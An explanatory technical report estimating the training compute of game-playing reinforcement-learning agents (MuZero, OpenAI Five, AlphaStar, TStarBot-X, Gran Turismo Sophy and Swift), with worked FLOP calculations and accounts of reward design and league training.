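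This result could be several times too low, because the learning TPUs may have spent part of the run waiting for new games. The paper gives MuZero's usual setting as 0.1 training samples per recorded position, which suggests a higher figure. If that held for Go, self-play produced about 20 billion positions and, at 800 search steps each, took 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The setting is only a rough guide, since on Atari the ratio works out nearer to 0.2. The evidence supports a range of 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, with learning taking no more than about 2% of the total.

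| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2.7 × 10^22 | Game length, reuse of the search tree |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3.2 × 10^23 | Game length, reuse of the search tree |
| MuZero, Go | 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 | Length of the run |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 2.4 × 10^20 to 4.5 × 10^20 | Utilisation |

The figures in the table support the conclusion that having to learn its own model did not raise MuZero's compute above that of a program that had the rules from the start. They do not show that learning the rules reduced the compute needed for Go, because MuZero also used half as many search steps per move as the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and a network less than half as deep. DeepMind compared MuZero with AlphaZero, not with the 40-day AlphaGo Zero.

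### A general method, but a new agent for each game

MuZero's learning algorithm applies to all 60 games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, using the hardware described above. The 57 Atari runs therefore took between 1.4 × 10^22 and 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in total. A network trained on Go could not use anything it had learned to play chess. Each of these agents scores as low as AlphaGo Zero on range of tasks, which weakens MuZero as evidence for the general claim.

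Repeating a run did not always give the same result. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, reports ten separate runs on each of five games. In Ms. Pacman, the standard deviation of the final scores was 7% of the mean. In Q*bert it was 81%, and the run used for the headline results scored less than a third of the ten-run average. The compute for one run therefore covers only one attempt, and some games may require several attempts to get a strong agent.

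MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. It averaged zero points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,753. A player has to climb ladders, avoid an enemy and reach a key before earning any points in that game, so an agent that explores at random almost never sees a reward. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of the game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. It used the same compute as in games where it scored a hundred times as much as a human, but its learned model and its search both depend on the agent having found some reward to plan towards.

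## Team and strategy video games: OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar play without tree search and run their networks once per action, so most of the arithmetic in their training probably went into updating weights rather than choosing actions, the reverse of AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI Five used about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP for learning, or roughly 9 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP including acting and simulation. OpenAI's published total covers only learning. AlphaStar used between 1.2 × 10^23 and 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, though readers' estimates from DeepMind's published hardware descriptions differ by a factor of 40.

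### How OpenAI Five learns Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a building called the ancient, and a team loses when its ancient is destroyed. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The game runs at 30 frames a second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that acts on every fourth frame. It makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

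For each decision, the network receives about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of every visible unit, and selects one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. A single LSTM (long short-term memory) layer contains 84% of the network's 159 million weights. This layer carries information from one decision to the next, so the agent can account for an enemy that has moved out of sight. Five copies of the network, with identical weights but separate memories, control the five heroes.

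The agent started from random play and learned by self-play, with the latest version playing itself in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%. The network also estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the network estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. It also limits how far the probabilities can shift in one update.

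A reward for winning alone would arrive after 20,000 decisions, with nothing to indicate which of them mattered. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for things that good players value, such as gaining gold and damaging enemy buildings. Destroying a barracks earned 6 points and winning earned only 5, but every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes a barracks was worth about 0.6. The agent also had to learn to work as a team, so each hero's reward was a mixture:

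reward = (1 − τ) × the hero's own reward + τ × the team's average reward

OpenAI raised τ, a parameter it called team spirit, from 0.3 to 1 during training. Heroes first learned to fight well individually and later to prioritize the team.

These extra rewards weaken the evidence that the agent learned to pursue a distant outcome on its own, but they may not have been necessary. In a small experiment without them, the agent still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, though it needed far more experience.

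On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Later that month it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

### What OpenAI's total leaves out

OpenAI Five is the only one of the six agents whose developers reported a total for training compute. By the time of the match against OG, the figure was 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days:

770 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Berner and colleagues calculated this figure by counting operations. They divided the run into segments between major changes. For each segment, they multiplied the number of weight updates by the number of GPUs and by the operations each GPU performed per update, which they took from a profiling tool. The result doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation, and they estimate its error at 5–10%.

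According to the paper's appendix, the total covers only the GPUs that updated the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of the run. The GPUs that chose actions during practice games accounted for another 30%, the CPUs that ran Dota 2 for 30%, and overhead for 10%. Epoch AI lists OpenAI Five at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP on 1,536 GPUs, the largest number that updated weights at any one time, so its figure also excludes the other hardware.

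A dollar spent on CPUs pays for much less arithmetic than a dollar spent on GPUs, so tripling the total to match the cost shares would overstate the compute. The network gives a better estimate of acting compute. OpenAI Five did not search and used each piece of experience about once, so acting took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a third as much compute as learning. About as many GPUs chose actions as updated weights, which suggests that the GPUs choosing actions spent much of their time waiting for the game.

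Training on each game several times would have reduced the share of compute used for acting. But in OpenAI's tests, using the same experience two or three times halved the speed of early training, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the agent from becoming competent.

Simulator compute is harder to estimate. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months, with 80,000 to 172,800 CPU cores running the game. *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019) implies a peak of roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a CPU of the period. If each CPU had 28 cores and ran at the 17% utilisation OpenAI had earlier assumed for CPUs, the simulator used between 1.5 × 10^22 and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since game logic consists largely of comparisons and memory lookups. The three components total 9 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

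Even this total excludes training done before the team restarted from scratch, as well as small studies and failed trials. Berner and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the figure with considerable caution.

### Rerun reached a higher level with a fifth of the compute

While the agent was training, OpenAI kept adding inputs, heroes and items, and Dota 2 itself went through several new versions. Starting again after every change would have taken too long, so the team used a set of techniques it called surgery, which adapts a trained network to a new design while preserving its skill. For example, when OpenAI added a new input, it set the weights on that input to zero, so the network behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new information. OpenAI performed more than twenty of these operations. One, in August 2018, doubled the size of the memory layer and raised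 the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million.

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final environment and network design. Training took two months and used 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) of learning compute. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

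An independent operation count supports the reported figure. Each update used 983,040 time steps with five heroes in each, and the network published a new version after every 32 updates. At the pace of the first 42 days, Rerun would have reached about 71,000 versions in its 55 days. Because most of the weights are in the memory layer, which uses each of them once per step, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight works reasonably well here:

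71,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 5 × 6 × 1.59 × 10^8 = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The reported total is about 20% higher, possibly because parts of the network apply the same weights to many units on the map. Rerun's total, including acting and simulator compute, is between 1.7 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Rerun is a better guide than the original run to how much compute this version of Dota 2 requires. It is a worse guide to what it took to get there the first time, because it relied on ten months of decisions about rewards, inputs and network design. OpenAI tested Rerun against OpenAI Five but not against OG, so its strength relative to humans is an inference.

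A slower run might have needed even less compute. In experiments on early training, Rerun's batch size led to learning about 2.5 times as fast as a batch one eighth the size, but required eight times the hardware. With the smaller batch, training would have taken around five months instead of two, but might have used only a third of the compute. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more as the agent improves, which would reduce the saving.

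Based on the same count of time steps, Rerun learned from about 9,000 years of play, seen from one team's side. Its training compute was low despite this slow learning because each decision took only roughly 3 × 10^8 to 5 × 10^8 FLOP per hero. AlphaGo Zero used about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per move in its longer run, more than 100,000 times as much.

### Planning several minutes ahead

Dota 2 tests whether an agent can learn from consequences that arrive thousands of decisions later. Reinforcement learning usually gives distant rewards less weight than immediate ones, by multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Berner and colleagues convert this factor into a time horizon:

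H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with steadily less weight.

OpenAI took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and kept training it with several longer ones. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested, which were between six and twelve minutes. The gains shrank towards the end of that range. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, so the network could learn from very distant effects of its decisions without searching through possible futures.

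The experiment is only limited evidence against the conjecture that compute requirements rise with a task's horizon, because the agent was already skilled when OpenAI lengthened its horizon and the smaller rewards still gave it feedback along the way. OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during the main run, but Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a horizon of at most 360 seconds. A longer horizon may have improved play, but it wasn't necessary to reach OpenAI Five's level.

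OpenAI also looked for signs of intermediate goals inside the network. It trained small additional networks to read the agent's memory and predict whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against OG, two heroes attacked a tower and the predictions for both rose. When the human players' heroes chased them away, the predictions fell to zero. Training these predictors did not change the agent's memory, so the information they used was already there.

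This is closer to evidence of subgoals than a record of moves is, and it shows the agent's expectations changing when opponents interfered. It does not prove that the agent had formed a plan, because a network that only recognised situations in which attacks usually follow could support the same predictions.

### The parts of Dota 2 that OpenAI left out

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, which abilities to upgrade, and which items a hero kept ready for use. They also controlled the courier that delivers purchases. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the purchases so that the agent would cope with opponents who bought different items.

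A separate program selected heroes before each match. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, and OpenAI used the network to estimate the chance of winning for each one. The program then worked backwards through the selection process to find the best choice at each turn, assuming the opponents would also choose well.

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as numbers instead of an image. Human players have to move their view around the map and click on units to get some of this information, while the agent received all of it at once. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds humans typically take to respond to a visual signal.

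Some of these restrictions probably lowered the compute by a large factor. Berner and colleagues say that drawing every frame for the agent to interpret would have multiplied the computation many times. The effect of the scripted purchases is less certain. They removed some long-term decisions from the agent's task, but OpenAI believed that the agent could eventually have played better if it made them itself.

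### AlphaStar begins by imitating humans

StarCraft II presents many of the same difficulties, but AlphaStar learned it differently. Each player usually controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. A typical game lasts about ten minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each step offers about 10^26 possible choices. A random sequence of actions will almost never build an effective air force, for example, because this requires thousands of suitable steps in the right order.

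DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recordings of human games. The network learned to predict the player's action at each moment from what the player could see. It also learned to follow a summary of the player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings the player built, so that a single network could reproduce many ways of playing. DeepMind then trained it on 16,000 winning games by especially strong players. Imitation alone produced agents rated above 84% of ranked human players.

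DeepMind then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind did not discount this reward over time, so a win counted in full however long the game lasted. Human games still guided the agent. It sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy from the recordings, and it was penalized for departing too far from the imitation network's choices.

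Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of human data in smaller experiments with one race, one map and 10^10 training steps. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
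| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

After 10^10 steps of reinforcement learning without human data, the agent scored below the game's built-in "very easy" computer player, which was rated 418. A much longer run might have done better.

Training on the recordings also took little compute compared with the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaStar chooses when to look at the game next, on average after 370 milliseconds, so a ten-minute game has about 1,600 decisions per player. One pass through both players' decisions in all the recordings would cover about 3 × 10^9 steps. Reinforcement learning processed some 2.3 × 10^12 steps, over 700 times as many. Vinyals and colleagues do not say how many passes DeepMind made, but ten would equal only a little over 1% of the reinforcement learning steps.

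### The league

In StarCraft II, many strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent trained by ordinary self-play can learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an earlier one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper, compares this to an agent chasing its tail. Playing against all past versions equally often prevents this but wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats.

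AlphaStar trained in a league of 12 agents that learned at the same time. Copies saved during training joined the league as fixed opponents, which no longer learned. There were three kinds of learning agent:

- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They played about half their games against past players, with the most difficult opponents appearing most often, and most of the rest against current main agents.
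- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. After finding one, or running out of time, an exploiter joined the league as a fixed opponent and started again from the imitation network.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

To favour difficult opponents, DeepMind gave each one a weight of (1 − p)^k, where p is the agent's chance of beating it and k is a constant. If k were 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would appear 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time, and one it always beat would not appear at all.

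By the end, the league had almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The exploiters used narrow strategies, while the main agents had learned to handle many different ones. In the smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

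Much of the compute went toward this robustness. Three quarters of the hardware was used to train nine of the 12 learning agents, whose only purpose was to be practice opponents for the other three.

### How strong AlphaStar became

DeepMind tested the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. After 44 days of league training, they ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level with all three races. They were already in the top 0.5% after 27 days, having used about 60% of the compute.

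AlphaStar played under tighter limits than OpenAI Five. It had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It also chose its own units and buildings. However, it was not shown to beat the world's best players under these conditions. DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* reports that an earlier version won 5–0 against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. That version played only Protoss on one map and could see all its visible units without moving a camera. MaNa then beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

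AlphaStar's Battle.net ratings are based on 30 to 90 games for each race, against players who didn't know they were playing it. The ratings therefore don't measure how it would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

### Chips, boards and the size of AlphaStar's run

Vinyals and colleagues report that each of the 12 agents used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. As with MuZero, the hardware estimate depends on whether a TPU means a chip or a board. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives a peak of 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s for a chip, while the benchmarking study gives 4.2 × 10^14 for a board of four chips. At 33% utilisation, the two readings give:

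12 × 32 × 3,801,600 seconds × 1.23 × 10^14 × 0.33 = 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

12 × 32 × 3,801,600 seconds × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.33 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

alexlyzhov obtained the larger figure in 2021. Robi Rahman later replied that the calculation had confused chips with boards and that the answer should be 6 × 10^22.

The paper's description of the training system shows that the 32 TPUs were boards, not single chips. Each agent used 16 devices with eight cores each to choose actions and another 128 cores to update weights, for a total of 256 cores. At two cores per chip, that is 128 chips, or 32 boards. Thirty-two single chips would have had only 64 cores, half the number used for updating weights alone. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) and The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) also give a total of 3,072 cores for the whole league. The Register put the cost of renting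 them at $3.2 million at Google's public prices.

The chips' speed is somewhat uncertain. Four chips would have a combined peak of 4.92 × 10^14 FLOP/s by Google Cloud's figure, 17% more than the benchmarking study gives for a board. Using the higher peak would raise the estimate to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The assumed 33% utilisation is a larger source of doubt, and it probably makes the estimate too high. It is applied to all the TPUs, but the half that chose actions should have done less arithmetic than the half that updated weights. AlphaStar learned from each piece of experience twice, which took as much compute as six forward passes, while choosing the action took one. Allowing for the opponent's actions, acting should have taken between a sixth and a third as much compute as learning. If the learning TPUs ran at 33%, the total falls to between 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP.

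An accurate operation count would need the size of every layer, so the number of weights alone cannot narrow this range. AlphaStar has 139 million weights, and the rule of 6 FLOP per weight gives only 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for learning. The rule undercounts because the network applies the same weights to each of up to 512 units and across a map of 128 × 128 points.

DeepMind ran the simulator for the league's games on about 1,800 CPUs with 28 cores each. Under the same assumptions as for OpenAI Five, these CPUs performed about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 1–2% of the total.

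| Run | Learning (FLOP) | Acting (FLOP) | Simulator (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10^22 | about 2 × 10^22 | up to 3 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Rerun | 1.3 × 10^22 | about 4 × 10^21 | up to 3 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 |
| AlphaStar | 1.0 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 | about 2 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^23 |

AlphaStar's total training compute is below the 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP estimated for AlphaGo Zero's longer run, although StarCraft II is in many ways the more complicated game. The difference is mainly due to AlphaGo Zero's use of tree search and AlphaStar's use of human examples, so it is weak evidence of which game is harder to learn.

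### The estimate based on 600 agents

A much higher figure for AlphaStar comes from the January 2019 version. DeepMind wrote that it had run the league for 14 days "using 16 TPUs for each agent", and a chart showed agents numbered up to 600. One early reading took this to mean that the league had grown until 600 agents were training at once, with half that number on average:

600 × 16 × 1,209,600 seconds × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

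A later online discussion treated the factor of one half as utilisation, which leaves the result unchanged. Under both readings, the calculation counts agents that had stopped learning. DeepMind explained that it froze the original competitors when new ones branched off. A frozen agent needs some compute when it serves as an opponent, but it does not occupy 16 TPUs for the rest of the run.

alexlyzhov identified this misreading and used the later paper, which distinguishes the 12 agents in training from the hundreds of saved players. The same mistake applied to the final league, with its nearly 900 players, would give about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, some 75 times too much. The compute of the January version remains unknown, because DeepMind did not say how many of its agents were learning at the same time.

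### A smaller StarCraft agent

TStarBot-X, an agent from the Chinese company Tencent, suggests that strong StarCraft play is possible with less compute, though on an easier version of the task. Han and colleagues trained it for 57 days on 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs. At 33% utilisation, this is 3 × 10^21 FLOP at the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, or 2 × 10^22 if the training made full use of the chip's faster low-precision units. The agent has 20 million weights, a seventh as many as AlphaStar, and processed less than a twentieth as many steps.

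In tests against invited players, TStarBot-X won all 24 games against two players in the Master league and 11 of 12 against two in Grandmaster, the league above it. But it played only Zerg, on one map, and did not have to use a camera. Four opponents are also too few to establish a rating, and Han and colleagues did not have access to the official league.

When Han and colleagues reproduced DeepMind's AlphaStar training method at a smaller scale, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole developed few other strategies. To avoid this, they started some exploiters from networks trained on particular human strategies. They also wrote rules to teach the agent basic facts about the game, such as which building a unit requires. These additions let the agent spend its practice on strategy.

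TStarBot-X beat expert players at one part of StarCraft II with less compute than AlphaStar used, but it relied on more human knowledge. The result doesn't show whether AlphaStar's full task, with three races, several maps and a camera, could be learned with a similar reduction in compute.

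## Racing cars and drones: Gran Turismo Sophy and Swift

Sony AI trained each Gran Turismo Sophy policy on a single data-centre GPU, and the University of Zurich trained Swift's policy on a gaming GPU in about an hour. By comparison, AlphaStar's final training run used 384 boards of Google's chips for 44 days. Updating Sophy's networks took between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^18 FLOP, although the consoles running the game may have performed more operations than that. Training Swift's policy took between 4 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly a billionth of AlphaStar's total. Neither policy processes images, and Swift uses separate software to estimate its position.

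### How Sophy learns to drive

Gran Turismo Sport is a PlayStation 4 game known for its realistic car physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Sophy, an agent that chooses two numbers ten times a second, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. Sophy gets the car's speed, acceleration and tyre loads, and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars, directly from the game rather than from screen images. It also gets 60 points along each edge of the track and along the centre line from a map, covering about the next six seconds of driving.

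The learning algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), trains two kinds of network. The policy, or actor, chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. Sophy's experience goes into a store of up to 10 million steps, from which the algorithm repeatedly draws batches. For each step in a batch, it moves the critic's prediction towards

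target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇ + γ⁷ × (critic's estimate seven steps later)

Here r₁ to r₇ are the rewards Sophy received over the next seven steps, and γ is 0.9896. The target also includes a small bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

Sophy's critic predicts 32 points on the distribution of possible future rewards, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the average. Sophy's critic can therefore distinguish a safe line through a corner from one that usually gains time but sometimes hits the wall. When Wurman and colleagues removed this feature, Sophy was no longer faster than the best human on the Lago Maggiore track.

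Sophy's time horizon is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9896), or about 10 seconds, by the formula that OpenAI used for Dota 2, while OpenAI Five's reached 14 minutes. Sophy mostly learned from consequences that arrived within a few corners, so it needed rewards at short intervals.

The main reward is the distance gained along the centre line since the last decision. Sophy loses reward for leaving the track, touching a wall or, on two of the three tracks, letting its tyres slip. These terms taught it to drive fast but did not reward winning enough, because it could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent. Sony AI therefore added a reward for gaining ground on any car up to 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead, and an equivalent penalty for losing ground.

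Fair driving was harder to express as a number, because human stewards consider context when they penalise drivers for unfair contact. When the team tried to calculate who was to blame for a collision, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The final version penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for the kinds that stewards were likely to punish.

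### Practice scenarios

Sony AI trained Sophy against a mixture of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the slower drivers built into the game, because self-play alone did not prepare it for humans. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself may run into the back of the human's car and receive a penalty.

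Some useful situations also occur too rarely for an agent to learn from them by chance. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind another car on a long straight, gains speed because the air resistance is lower there, and then pulls out to overtake. This may happen only a few times in a race, or not at all. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, Sophy learns to pass only on the left.

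A retired competitive driver helped Wurman and colleagues identify a few critical situations on each track, and they started many practice runs in those situations. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, these included a start with eight cars, a slingshot pass and the final chicane (a tight sequence of bends). Simple controllers steered some opponents along chosen paths to give Sophy more varied practice. In other practice runs, Sophy drove alone or started near one, two, three or seven opponents.

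Sophy practised all these scenarios throughout training, but random batches sometimes contained too few examples of one skill, and Sophy lost that skill. The team therefore kept experience from different scenarios in separate stores and fixed the share of each batch that came from each store. On Sarthe, the team also saved situations in which Sophy had lost control and used them as starting points for more practice.

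### The loss in July 2021 and the win in October

Sophy first raced a team of leading human drivers on 2 July 2021. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts that in internal tests a week earlier, Sophy had deliberately hit opponents and blocked them aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that it would be disqualified. The Sony AI team changed the rewards and trained new agents within the week.

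Four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on three tracks. Points ranged from 10 for first place to 1 for eighth, and the last race, on Sarthe, counted double. Sophy won two of the three races, but the humans won the match 86–70.

Sony AI then enlarged the networks, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. In the rematch on 21 October, with the same drivers, cars and tracks, Sophy took the first two places in every race and won 104–52. Because the team made all these changes together, the result does not isolate the effect of the larger networks.

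One incident at Sarthe is good evidence that Sophy can recover from disturbances. The Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, then came back to win. But Sophy remained weak at strategy, and often overtook at the first opportunity even when waiting would have been better.

The evidence for Sophy's speed extends beyond its two matches against one team, which are a small sample. In separate time trials, it beat three other leading drivers on all three tracks, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. Wurman and colleagues also compared 100 of its laps on each track with the best laps of thousands of players. Only one player, on one track, had a best lap within the range of Sophy's times.

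Sophy responds in about 25 milliseconds, while a professional athlete takes 200 to 250. Its faster reactions do not explain these lap times, because it still drove faster than any human on Lago Maggiore when the team retrained it with an added delay of 250 milliseconds.

### Two estimates of Sophy's compute

Wurman and colleagues trained each racing policy for 7 to 12 days on either one Nvidia V100 GPU or half of an Nvidia A100. A V100 has a peak of about 1.57 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At 33% utilisation, the hardware estimate is

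7 days: 604,800 seconds × 1.57 × 10^13 × 0.33 = 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP

12 days: 1,036,800 seconds × 1.57 × 10^13 × 0.33 = 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP

Half an A100 has about 60% of that peak. Both chips have low-precision units, which are about 8 times as fast on the V100 and 16 times as fast on the A100, so the hardware alone can't rule out a total above 10^19 FLOP.

Counting operations can narrow the range. The October policy has four hidden layers of 2,048 units. With roughly 650 inputs, 540 of them track coordinates, it has about 1.4 × 10^7 weights and needs 2.8 × 10^7 FLOP per forward pass. The critics are about the same size.

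QR-SAC needs many more passes per example than ordinary training. It uses two critics and relies on the lower estimate, which prevents excessive optimism. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic to calculate the targets. The code published with the paper implies the following compute for each example:

| Step | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| Policy chooses an action for the later situation | 1 |
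| Two critic copies evaluate that action | 2 |
| Two critics learn from the target | 6 |
| Policy chooses a new action and learns | 3 |
| Two critics evaluate the new action and calculate how changing it would alter the reward | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last step takes two passes per critic instead of three because it doesn't update the critics' weights. Each update uses a batch of 1,024 examples, and an epoch contains 6,000 updates:

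16 × 2.8 × 10^7 × 1,024 × 6,000 = 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP per epoch

Wurman and colleagues do not give the number of epochs for the October policies, but their chart of how well Sophy retained the slingshot pass covers epochs 1,000 to 2,000. Training for that many epochs would take 2.8 × 10^18 to 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP, almost the same as the hardware estimate. The inputs are too uncertain to expect such close agreement, but given the match, training probably did not make heavy use of the low-precision units.

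The time-trial agents provide a second check. The team trained 15 of them on Lago Maggiore, and all became faster than the best human, most within 10 days and the slowest after 25. At 33% utilisation, 25 days on a V100 is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. The chart of these runs extends to about 10,000 epochs, which gives 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP for the agents' smaller, two-layer network.

Most of this compute went into small improvements. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) reports that Sophy could complete a lap after an hour of training and was close to the top 10% of human players after a day, which took about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. It needed another eight to ten days to become consistently faster than every human.

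### The PlayStations may have used more

Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so Sony AI needed many consoles to collect experience quickly. A time-trial agent trained on 10 PlayStation 4s and a racing agent on 21, with one console in each case used mainly to test new versions of the agent. Each console could run 20 cars at once. Each time-trial training run included more than 45,000 hours of driving, or about five years.

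Choosing the actions took little compute. Twenty consoles with 20 cars each, with each car making ten decisions a second, would need 4,000 forward passes a second. Over 12 days this comes to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, about 2% of the compute for learning.

Running the game may have taken much more. A PlayStation 4's graphics processor has a peak of 1.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so 21 consoles have about two and a half times the peak of one V100. At 33% utilisation they would perform

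21 × 1.84 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 604,800 to 1,036,800 seconds = 7.7 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

However, a graphics processor in a game mostly draws images, which Sophy did not use. The physics probably ran mainly on the consoles' CPUs, each with a peak of about 10^11 FLOP/s. At the 17% utilisation that OpenAI assumed for CPUs, 21 of these CPUs would perform only 2 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^17 operations.

Sophy's total therefore depends on whether unused graphics count as training compute. One racing policy took about 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP without them, or between 1 × 10^19 and 2 × 10^19 if they are included. Sony AI trained a separate policy for each track, so the October match required at least three runs.

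### How Swift divides seeing from flying

Swift flies a quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, through a sequence of square gates. Human pilots do this using a live video feed. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) splits the task between a perception system, which estimates where the drone is, and a control policy, which outputs flight commands.

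The perception system estimates the drone's motion from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. These estimates drift during fast flight. A second neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images 30 times a second, and the system compares the corners with a map of the track to calculate the drone's position. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses this position to correct the drift.

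The policy receives only 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, 12 give the relative positions of the next gate's four corners, and four repeat the previous action. The policy outputs the total thrust and the rotation rate about each of three axes, the same commands a human pilot gives. Conventional flight-control software converts these into motor signals.

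Swift's policy learned in simulation through proximal policy optimization, the algorithm also used for OpenAI Five. It earned reward for moving towards the next gate, keeping the gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 points for crashing. The camera reward helped because the perception system locates the drone more accurately when a gate is in view.

### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

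A policy trained only in an idealised simulator performs poorly on a real drone. Air flow around the propellers is hard to model, and the perception system makes errors that a simple simulator leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected both problems with a small amount of real flight:

1. They trained a first policy in simulation.
2. They flew it over the full three-lap race distance three times on the real track, about 50 seconds in total. External motion-capture cameras measured the drone's exact position and guided the policy, while the onboard sensors also recorded data.
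3. They compared the onboard estimates with the exact measurements to find the perception errors, and compared the real accelerations with the simulated ones.
4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and continued training there.

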